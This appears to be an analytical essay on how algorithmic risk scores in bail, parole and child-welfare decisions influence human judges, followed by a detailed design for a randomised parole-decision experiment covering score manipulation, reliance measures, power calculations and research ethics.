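Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The PSA trials support this on average, since the tool brought only about six decisions in 100 into line with its recommendation. But the change was considerable for people with a score of 5 in Dane County, whose share of signature bonds fell by 13 percentage points.

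They also describe the Dane County result as null, which is true for errors and crime but not for decisions, where the final report found statistically significant changes. They call the trial reasonably powered, but the 1,891 early cases were too few to detect the small reduction in errors that one might expect from changing about one decision in 18.

Their review cites a meta-analysis by Viljoen and others of 22 observational studies, which found what the review calls small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. The odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63. At that ratio, a court that would have locked up 50 people out of 100 would lock up about 39, which is not a small change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For instance, a county that adopts a risk tool may introduce other reforms at the same time. The randomised trials are therefore better evidence, even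 though there are fewer.

The Allegheny results suggest that risk tools may have more than modest effects outside the courts. The change there was large, but it came with a rule about supervisors, and the researchers did not assign the tool at random.

### Why laboratory effects look larger

Part of the gap between laboratory and field results arises because the studies measured different things. Laypeople moved their probability estimates a third of the way or more towards a displayed score, and professionals gave very different estimates when a label changed. A bail decision is closer to a yes-or-no answer. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, laypeople's yes-or-no answers matched the program's advice 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, the same increase as for judges in Dane County.

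Another part comes from experiments using false scores. The judge in Dane County already agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases, so the PSA could change the choice between a signature bond and cash bail in only the other 30%. An experiment that raises or lowers every score creates many more disagreements.

Judges in real cases have other information, which should make them rely less on a score. Such information seems to have protected children when the hotline displayed scores that were too low. The two PSA trials give this explanation little support. Utah judges decided without a hearing or input from lawyers, yet seeing the PSA reduced their disagreements with it by only about a tenth, compared with about a fifth in Dane County. The courts differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that extra information makes judges rely more on a score.

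Most decisions also depend on more than risk. Dane County judges must consider a person's ties to the community, and hotline workers also consider recent investigations and available staff. Allegheny County could investigate only a limited number of families. A high score could move a family to the front of the queue, but raising every score by two points could not have led to many more investigations. An experiment in which people judge one case at a time has no such limit.

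Some judges may not want to use the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people rely less on a prediction after seeing it fail or when they feel it takes away their control. Such resistance could explain Utah's many overrides and Virginia's declining use of its instrument, but judges may also understand the tool and think its recommendations too harsh or too lenient. Researchers would need to know the judges' reasons as well as their decisions to distinguish these explanations.

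Like the parole trial, the PSA trials may understate the score's influence, because officials who see the score in some cases may apply what they have learned from it to cases where they don't see it.

### Whether judges became more alike

None of the published results from Dane County, Utah or Allegheny County compares how much officials differ from one another with and without the tool. Closer agreement with the tool's recommendations does not show that judges agree more with one another, because their decisions can differ more if some judges follow the tool more than others.

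Fogliato and colleagues, citing Stevenson and Doleac among others, attribute the disappointing effects of risk tools on incarceration largely to wide differences in how closely judges follow them. In Kentucky, judges in whiter counties followed the tool's recommendations more often, and the tool appears to have made a defendant's treatment depend more on where the case was heard.

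## How to design a study that shows different scores for one case

None of the experiments with professionals combined a numerical score that varied for the same case, a request for a decision, and enough participants to measure disagreement. Suppose a research team sets out to do all three and recruits people who make parole decisions. Each participant works alone, reads six short case files, and chooses how many more months to hold each prisoner, from 0 to 60. The wide scale lets strict participants choose long terms. The team picks cases that few people would parole immediately, so that decisions don't cluster at zero.

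### Scores and arms

Each case appears with its real base expectancy score, a score 10 points lower or a score 10 points higher, so a man whose real score is 60% appears with 50%, 60% or 70%. Two scores would be enough to measure the average effect, but not to check whether raising and lowering the score have equal effects. In the federal trial, members seemed to move down towards a bad score more readily than up towards a good one. If lowering the score from 60% to 50% adds two months and raising it to 70% changes nothing, using only 50% and 70% would make the effect look like a steady 0.1 months per point.

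The team makes three versions of the six-case booklet and gives each person one at random:

| | Cases 1 and 4 | Cases 2 and 5 | Cases 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 points lower | Real score | 10 points higher |
| Version 2 | Real score | 10 points higher | 10 points lower |
| Version 3 | 10 points higher | 10 points lower | Real score |

Each participant judges six cases once each, two with a lowered score, two with the real score and two with a raised score. A severe participant therefore raises the averages for all three kinds of score equally, so her severity can't be mistaken for an effect of the score, as it could in the 1971 study. The team also shuffles the order of the cases for each person, because people may be stricter or more careless by the sixth case.

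Participants should not discuss the cases, because discussion brings their decisions closer together whether or not the score does. It also reduces how much information each person adds. If the team randomises groups of eight who talk before deciding, and the correlation between two decisions from the same group is .3, then 104 people give only about as precise an estimate of the average decision as 34 people working alone.

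The team assigns participants to five arms:

| Arm | What participants do for each case |
|---|---|
| File only | Read the file and decide |
| Score only | Read the file with its score and decide |
| Estimate only | Read the file, estimate the chance of success, reconsider the estimate and decide |
| Estimate, then score | Read the file, estimate, see the score, revise the estimate and decide |
| Random number | As in "estimate, then score", but with a number they know is random |

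The score-only arm provides the main result, because its members work the way a board with an experience table would. Comparing this arm with the file-only arm shows whether people disagree less when they have a score.

The study needs the other arms because asking for an estimate changed decisions in the federal trial. If everyone were asked for one, the study would measure the score's effect only on people already prompted to think about risk. Comparing "estimate only" with "file only" measures the effect of asking. Comparing "estimate, then score" with "score only" shows whether people respond differently to a score after making their own estimate. That question is still open. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites studies in which people followed a recommendation more when they saw it first, but the opposite happened in one of the online experiments.

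A second look may change an answer even without new information, so people in the estimate-only arm also reconsider their estimates. If their estimates change by three points on average, and the estimates of people who see a score change by eight, the score did not cause the full eight-point change.

### What to record

Researchers who study advice call the sequence of first answer, advice and second answer a judge-advisor system. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used it for yes-or-no decisions, but gave participants advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a pilot with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This shortcut saves time, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement. It would also work badly in a parole study, because a score that confirms a member's estimate may still change his decision by making him more confident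 in that estimate.

The team always shows the score in the arms that have one. It records the first estimate, the revised estimate and the months held separately, and does not let participants change the first estimate later. Participants give their estimates on a scale from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, because coarse steps make it easy to copy the score. The team needs only one scale. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) collected both a percentage and a rating from "remote" to "nearly certain", found that the two were highly correlated (.77), and analysed only the percentages.

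The score appears as a percentage, without a recommended decision. A recommendation may change how people weigh the consequences as well as what they believe about the risk. According to *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, Albright's study of bail decisions found that recommendations affected judges' risk preferences. If a score came with the words "parole recommended", the team could not tell whether the percentage or the words had shortened the time held.

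Participants do not learn what happened to the prisoners until the end of the study. In the 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people's predictions matched the tool's less often when they received outcome feedback. In one pair of groups, the predictions matched 76% of the time without feedback and 66% with it. Feedback would also show participants that some of the altered scores were poor predictions.

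Checks on whether people are reading carefully should come before random assignment, because excluding people after they have seen a score can distort the comparison. This may have happened in the experiment with four risk labels. In the 2022 experiment, 369 of the 862 people recruited failed such checks.

### When one case affects the next

The scores a participant has already seen affect how she responds to the next one. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways earlier cases might change how readily a judge follows a tool. She may follow it more if she sees it in a larger share of her cases, because she prefers to decide all of them by one method. She may follow it less as the number of high-risk predictions grows, because she can act on only a limited number of them, or after she sees it make mistakes.

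Suppose, in a simple version of Raji and Liu's model, that a judge uses the tool only if it has appeared in more than 60% of her cases so far. A trial that shows it in a random half of her cases would find almost no effect, even though she would follow it every time if the court adopted it. Raji and Liu simulated such effects using data from the Dane County trial, so their results show possible problems rather than observed ones.

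The parole study deals with all three possibilities. Participants in the arms with scores see a score in every case, and those in the file-only and estimate-only arms never see one. Each participant who sees scores gets two lowered and two raised ones, so the six scores have the same average in every version of the booklet. Participants never learn the outcomes, so they can't count the tool's mistakes.

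*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found, as Green and Chen had, that people who constantly see advice learn to imitate it in the estimates they give before seeing it. The team should therefore measure unaided judgement from the estimate-only arm or from each person's first case.

In the same experiment, participants responded more to advice when they received it only some of the time, which seems to contradict the idea that more exposure means more reliance. The paper suggests that people get used to constant advice. But the selective system gave advice when it was likely to be better than the participant's own prediction, so participants may have responded to the quality of the advice rather than its scarcity.

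### Anchoring or reasonable use

Researchers can call a shift towards the score a bias only if they know what a sensible person would have done with the information participants had. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI advice. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten had given participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best response.

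By that standard, researchers running a parole study must tell participants the overall success rate before they begin, such as 60 out of every 100 prisoners in files like these. They must also explain beforehand how accurate the score is, how accurate people are without it, and how they will judge participants' answers.

The team can pay participants for their estimates using a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Green and Chen used one that sets the reward at 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Someone who thinks a prisoner has a 70% chance of success expects a reward of 0.79 if she reports 70% and 0.70 if she reports 100%. The team should also judge her by the expected reward and not by what that one prisoner later did, because 70% can be the best estimate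 for a man who fails.

A decision about how many months to hold someone has no correct release date to compare it with. The study can therefore show that a score changed the decision, but researchers can call only the estimates biased.

The team next finds the best weight for the score, using several hundred closed cases with known outcomes. Each member of a separate group of decision-makers, the companion group, estimates the chance of success in 20 of these cases without seeing the scores. The team then combines these estimates with the real scores, trying different weights for the score. The best weight is the one that gives the smallest average squared difference between the combined estimates and the outcomes.

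The random-number arm tests whether an irrelevant number changes participants' decisions. Each participant draws a card marked 50, 60 or 70 from a shuffled pack and writes the number on the form where other participants see the score. Because participants draw the number themselves, they know it has nothing to do with the prisoner.

Suppose the best weight for the real score is 0.4, people give the displayed score a weight of 0.5, and the anchoring index for the random number is 0.05. People then rely on the score somewhat too much, and seeing any number may account for half of the excess. The other half might come from overrating the tool, or from relevant numbers anchoring people more strongly than random ones. If the best weight were 0.7, the same participants would be relying on the score too little, even though the random number also shifted their judgments.

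### Following advice and choosing when to follow it

A person can give a score the right weight on average but follow it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate mistakes in how much people rely on a tool from mistakes in when they rely on it. They do this for choices with a right answer, such as a yes-or-no prediction of success on parole. They examine what people do when their own answer differs from the tool's, and measure mistakes by how bad their consequences are.

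In an invented example, a participant and a tool disagree about 100 prisoners, so exactly one is right in each case. In 60 cases the file contains nothing unusual, and the tool is right in 80%. In the other 40 the file describes something the tool leaves out, such as a firm offer of work, and the tool is right in 25%.

| Way of deciding | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 42 |
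| Always follow the tool | 58 |
| Follow the tool only in the 60 ordinary cases | 78 |
| Follow the tool in 50 of the ordinary cases | 72 |
| What she does: follow it in 40 ordinary and 10 unusual cases | 61 |

Guo and colleagues call the better of the two fixed policies, here 58, the rational baseline. The rational benchmark, 78, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who can tell from the file when the tool is more likely to be right. The difference of 20 is the most anyone could gain from combining the two sources.

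The participant follows the tool in 50 of the 100 cases. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it equally often would choose 50 ordinary cases and get 72 right. The reliance loss is what she loses by following the tool too seldom:

(78 − 72) / 20 = 0.30

The discrimination loss is what she loses by following it in the wrong cases:

(72 − 61) / 20 = 0.55

She therefore achieves only 15% of the possible gain. Telling her to trust the tool more could recover at most 30%. She would gain more from learning which cases the tool handles badly.

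Guo and colleagues applied this method to published experiments, and it changed the explanation of why people performed worse than they could have. In an experiment with questions from an American law school entrance test, participants accepted the AI's answers too often, but this added little to their loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using people's answers. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the online experiment in which some people estimated a defendant's risk before seeing the model's estimate. Those people had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the model's estimate at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

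The method requires each person's own answer, real advice and a known outcome, so the team applies it to the companion group. These participants first work through all of their 20 cases without scores, so that they can't imitate the tool in their unaided answers. They then go through the same cases with the real scores and give a second yes-or-no prediction for each. The method does not work for months held or for percentages, because a person can choose a figure between her own and the tool's.

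The benchmark is also easy to set too high. If every file is unique, a computer can pick the right answer for each one by looking up the outcome, which no decision-maker could do. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark calculated this way as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the better policy for each group and check it on data they had set aside.

### Analysing the shift and the spread

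For the average shift, the team fits a model with a term for each person, each case and the displayed score:

d = a + c + gx + error

Here d is the time held in months, a is the person's general severity, c is the case's own level, and x is the displayed score minus the real one: −10, 0 or +10. The effect of the score is g, in months per point. In the earlier invented example, where a score of 70% led to two months less than a score of 50%, g is −0.1. If d is a revised estimate instead of months, g is the weight that people put on the score.

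The team should also let the weight g differ between people and between cases. Differences between people matter because unequal weights can increase disagreement. To check whether lowering and raising the score have equally large effects, the team replaces gx with a separate effect for each.

The team needs a separate test for spread, because this model describes averages. For each decision, the team calculates the distance in months from the median decision of people who saw the same case with the same score. It then compares the average distance in the score-only and file-only arms. Pooling people who saw different scores would overstate the spread, because the score itself pushes their decisions apart. In the invented example, this would hide about a sixth of the reduction in spread.

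Distances from a median are slightly too small in small groups. The score-only arm divides into three groups for each case, so the team should randomly divide the file-only arm into three as well.

A randomisation test then checks whether the difference between the arms is larger than chance would produce. It shuffles people between the arms, keeping each person's six distances together, because someone who is unusually severe in one case will often be unusually severe in the others.

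### How many people the study needs

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size in 80% of repetitions. For a difference between two means, with a test at the 5% level and normally distributed data, the number of people in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. For a shift of 2 months and a standard deviation of 5.14 months, n is about 104.

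For a difference in spread, the calculation uses the ratio of the two variances:

n = 1 + 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / [ln(variance without a score / variance with a score)]²

In the invented example, the variances are 30.76 and 26.44 (standard deviations of 5.55 and 5.14 months). The study would need about 1,370 people in each arm to detect this drop, 13 times as many as it would need to detect the shift in the mean.

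| Effect to detect in a single case | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Spread of estimates falls from 12 to 6 points | about 18 |
| Spread of time held falls from 2.60 to 1.56 months | about 32 |
| Mean time held shifts by 2 months | about 104 |
| Mean time held shifts by 1 month | about 415 |
| Spread of time held falls from 5.55 to 5.14 months | about 1,370 |

A small study can detect that a score makes people's estimates more similar but have almost no chance of detecting a smaller effect of the same kind on their decisions.

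Giving each person six cases helps, but by different amounts. Let ρ be the correlation between one person's decisions on any two cases, after removing the differences between the cases themselves. With k cases each, the number of people needed to compare mean time held between arms falls to a fraction (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k of the number for one case. For spread, the fraction is (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)/k. Comparing different scores within the same arm gains most, because each person serves as her own comparison. With ρ = .5 and six cases:

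| Comparison | One case each | Six cases each |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered against raised scores, 2-month shift | 208 people in all | about 26 in all |
| Two arms, 2-month difference in the mean | 104 per arm | about 61 per arm |
| Two arms, spread falls from 5.55 to 5.14 months | 1,370 per arm | about 515 per arm |

If people differ mainly in how severe they are across all cases, adding more cases does little to improve the test of spread. With ρ = .9, the test would still need about 1,150 people per arm.

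With ρ = .5, about 60 people in each of the five arms would be enough to measure the average shift well and to detect a 20% fall in the spread of decisions, but usually not a 7% fall. In the random-number arm, final estimates from 60 people would be enough to detect an anchoring index of about 0.15, but probably not one of 0.05. To rule out small changes in spread, a team will have to combine participants from several agencies. Otherwise, it will have to report a margin of error that includes such changes.

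The invented standard deviation may be too low. In the trial that the National Council on Crime and Delinquency ran with the federal board, the standard deviation of time held ranged from 7.3 to 8.5 months across the four groups. Those figures include differences between prisoners, so the spread for a single case should be smaller. But if that spread were 8 months, detecting a 2-month shift in one case would take about 250 people per arm.

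Real decisions may not follow a normal curve. Among men with the best scores in the group with only the table, the average was 4.0 months and the standard deviation 4.1. Since nobody can serve less than zero months, many of those decisions must have been at or near zero, with a few long ones. The test of spread is especially sensitive to extreme values. Kurtosis, a measure of how common they are, is 3 for a normal curve. If it were 5, the test would need twice as many people. A pilot with 30 or 40 people, followed by simulated experiments based on their answers, is a safer guide for choosing the sample size than the formulas.

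Adding participants does not make up for having too few cases. If the true shift varies between cases with a standard deviation of 1.5 months, the average over six cases has a standard error of about 0.6 months, however many people take part. Drawing each person's six cases from a pool of 24 would halve that error, but each case would then have a quarter as many readers, so the spread for each one would be harder to measure.

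### Keeping altered scores believable

Participants may disregard a score that contradicts the case file. The experienced trainees who read breast imaging reports gave badly wrong estimates almost no weight. If some participants in the parole study disbelieve a score and others accept it, the average shift will be too small, and the spread may grow for a reason that would not arise with a real tool.

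Changes of 10 points are small compared with the 41-point range in parole board members' opinions of one prisoner in 1971. Before the main study, the team can ask a few people to estimate the risk without seeing a score, then drop any case where an altered score falls outside the range of most estimates. The case file should also leave out the items and points behind the score, since a reader who adds them up will see that the score was changed.

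The team waits until the end to ask participants how believable each score seemed, because asking earlier would make them suspicious of later scores. The main analysis includes participants who doubted the scores, since excluding them would leave different kinds of people in each group. The team also reports how the result changes without them.

A better solution is to use different scores that are all genuine. In their 2022 experiment, Fogliato and colleagues built two models to predict rearrest. Each was right about 66% of the time, but they sometimes disagreed about the same person. The researchers switched between the models to vary how often the tool agreed with a participant, and could truthfully tell everyone that the predictions came from a well-calibrated model. A model is well calibrated if its percentages match how often the outcome occurs.

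For the parole study, the team would look for prisoners who get different scores, such as 52% and 69%, from two equally accurate experience tables, and randomly choose which score each participant sees. If the team always showed the higher score, the scores shown would tend to be too favourable for these men, even if both tables were accurate overall. The team could use only cases where the tables disagree, and these may be unusually hard. Participants in the 2022 experiment made correct predictions in 73% of its easy cases and 45% of its hard ones, and the researchers had picked most of the hard cases because the models disagreed on them.

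### Deception, debriefing and live cases

If the scores are not genuine, the researchers are deceiving the participants. Participants may be willing to accept this, but telling them the details beforehand would spoil the experiment. The consent form can say that some facts in the files have been changed. Afterwards, the team tells each person which scores it altered and why, gives the real scores, and offers to delete the person's answers. This matters more for professionals than for the public, because a parole examiner who leaves with a false idea of how the table rates car thieves may apply it to a real case the next day. If colleagues from one office take part in the same week, the team can debrief them before they return to ordinary work without tipping off those who have yet to take part.

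Debriefing cannot repair the harm if the case is real. In the invented example, a score 20 points too low adds two months to the time a prisoner serves. Showing such scores for 100 prisoners would keep them in prison for about 200 extra months in total. They would not have agreed to take part, and they could not get the time back. Scores that are too high could lead a board to release someone it would otherwise have held, and that person might harm someone. The researchers would also be giving the board evidence they knew to be false.

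Researchers can still randomise whether officials see a true score, as they did with the federal parole board and in Dane County. This is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the score improves decisions. To limit what officials carry over from one case to another, the agency can randomly assign them to see the score in all, half or none of their cases, and randomly choose which cases make up the half. Researchers can then estimate how much officials have learned from the tool by comparing the no-score cases of those who see it half the time with the cases of those who never see it. This design needs many officials, so it would not work in a county with a single court commissioner.

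An agency with two equally accurate tools could randomise which tool's genuine score an official sees. It would have to be willing to use either tool for anyone, and check during the trial that neither was leading to worse outcomes.

Researchers should alter scores only in closed cases, where no decision can affect the prisoner. A full file from a case that ended years ago, with names and dates changed, includes the contradictions and gaps that a short vignette leaves out. A simulated hearing is closer still to a board's work. An actor plays the prisoner from a fixed script, so every participant hears the same answers. Each participant writes down a decision, which the team analyses, and then has to defend it to a colleague. Each hearing takes far longer than a written file, so a sensible plan is to run the main study on paper and repeat one or two of its cases as hearings, to test whether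 the score still affects decisions when participants meet the prisoner face to face.
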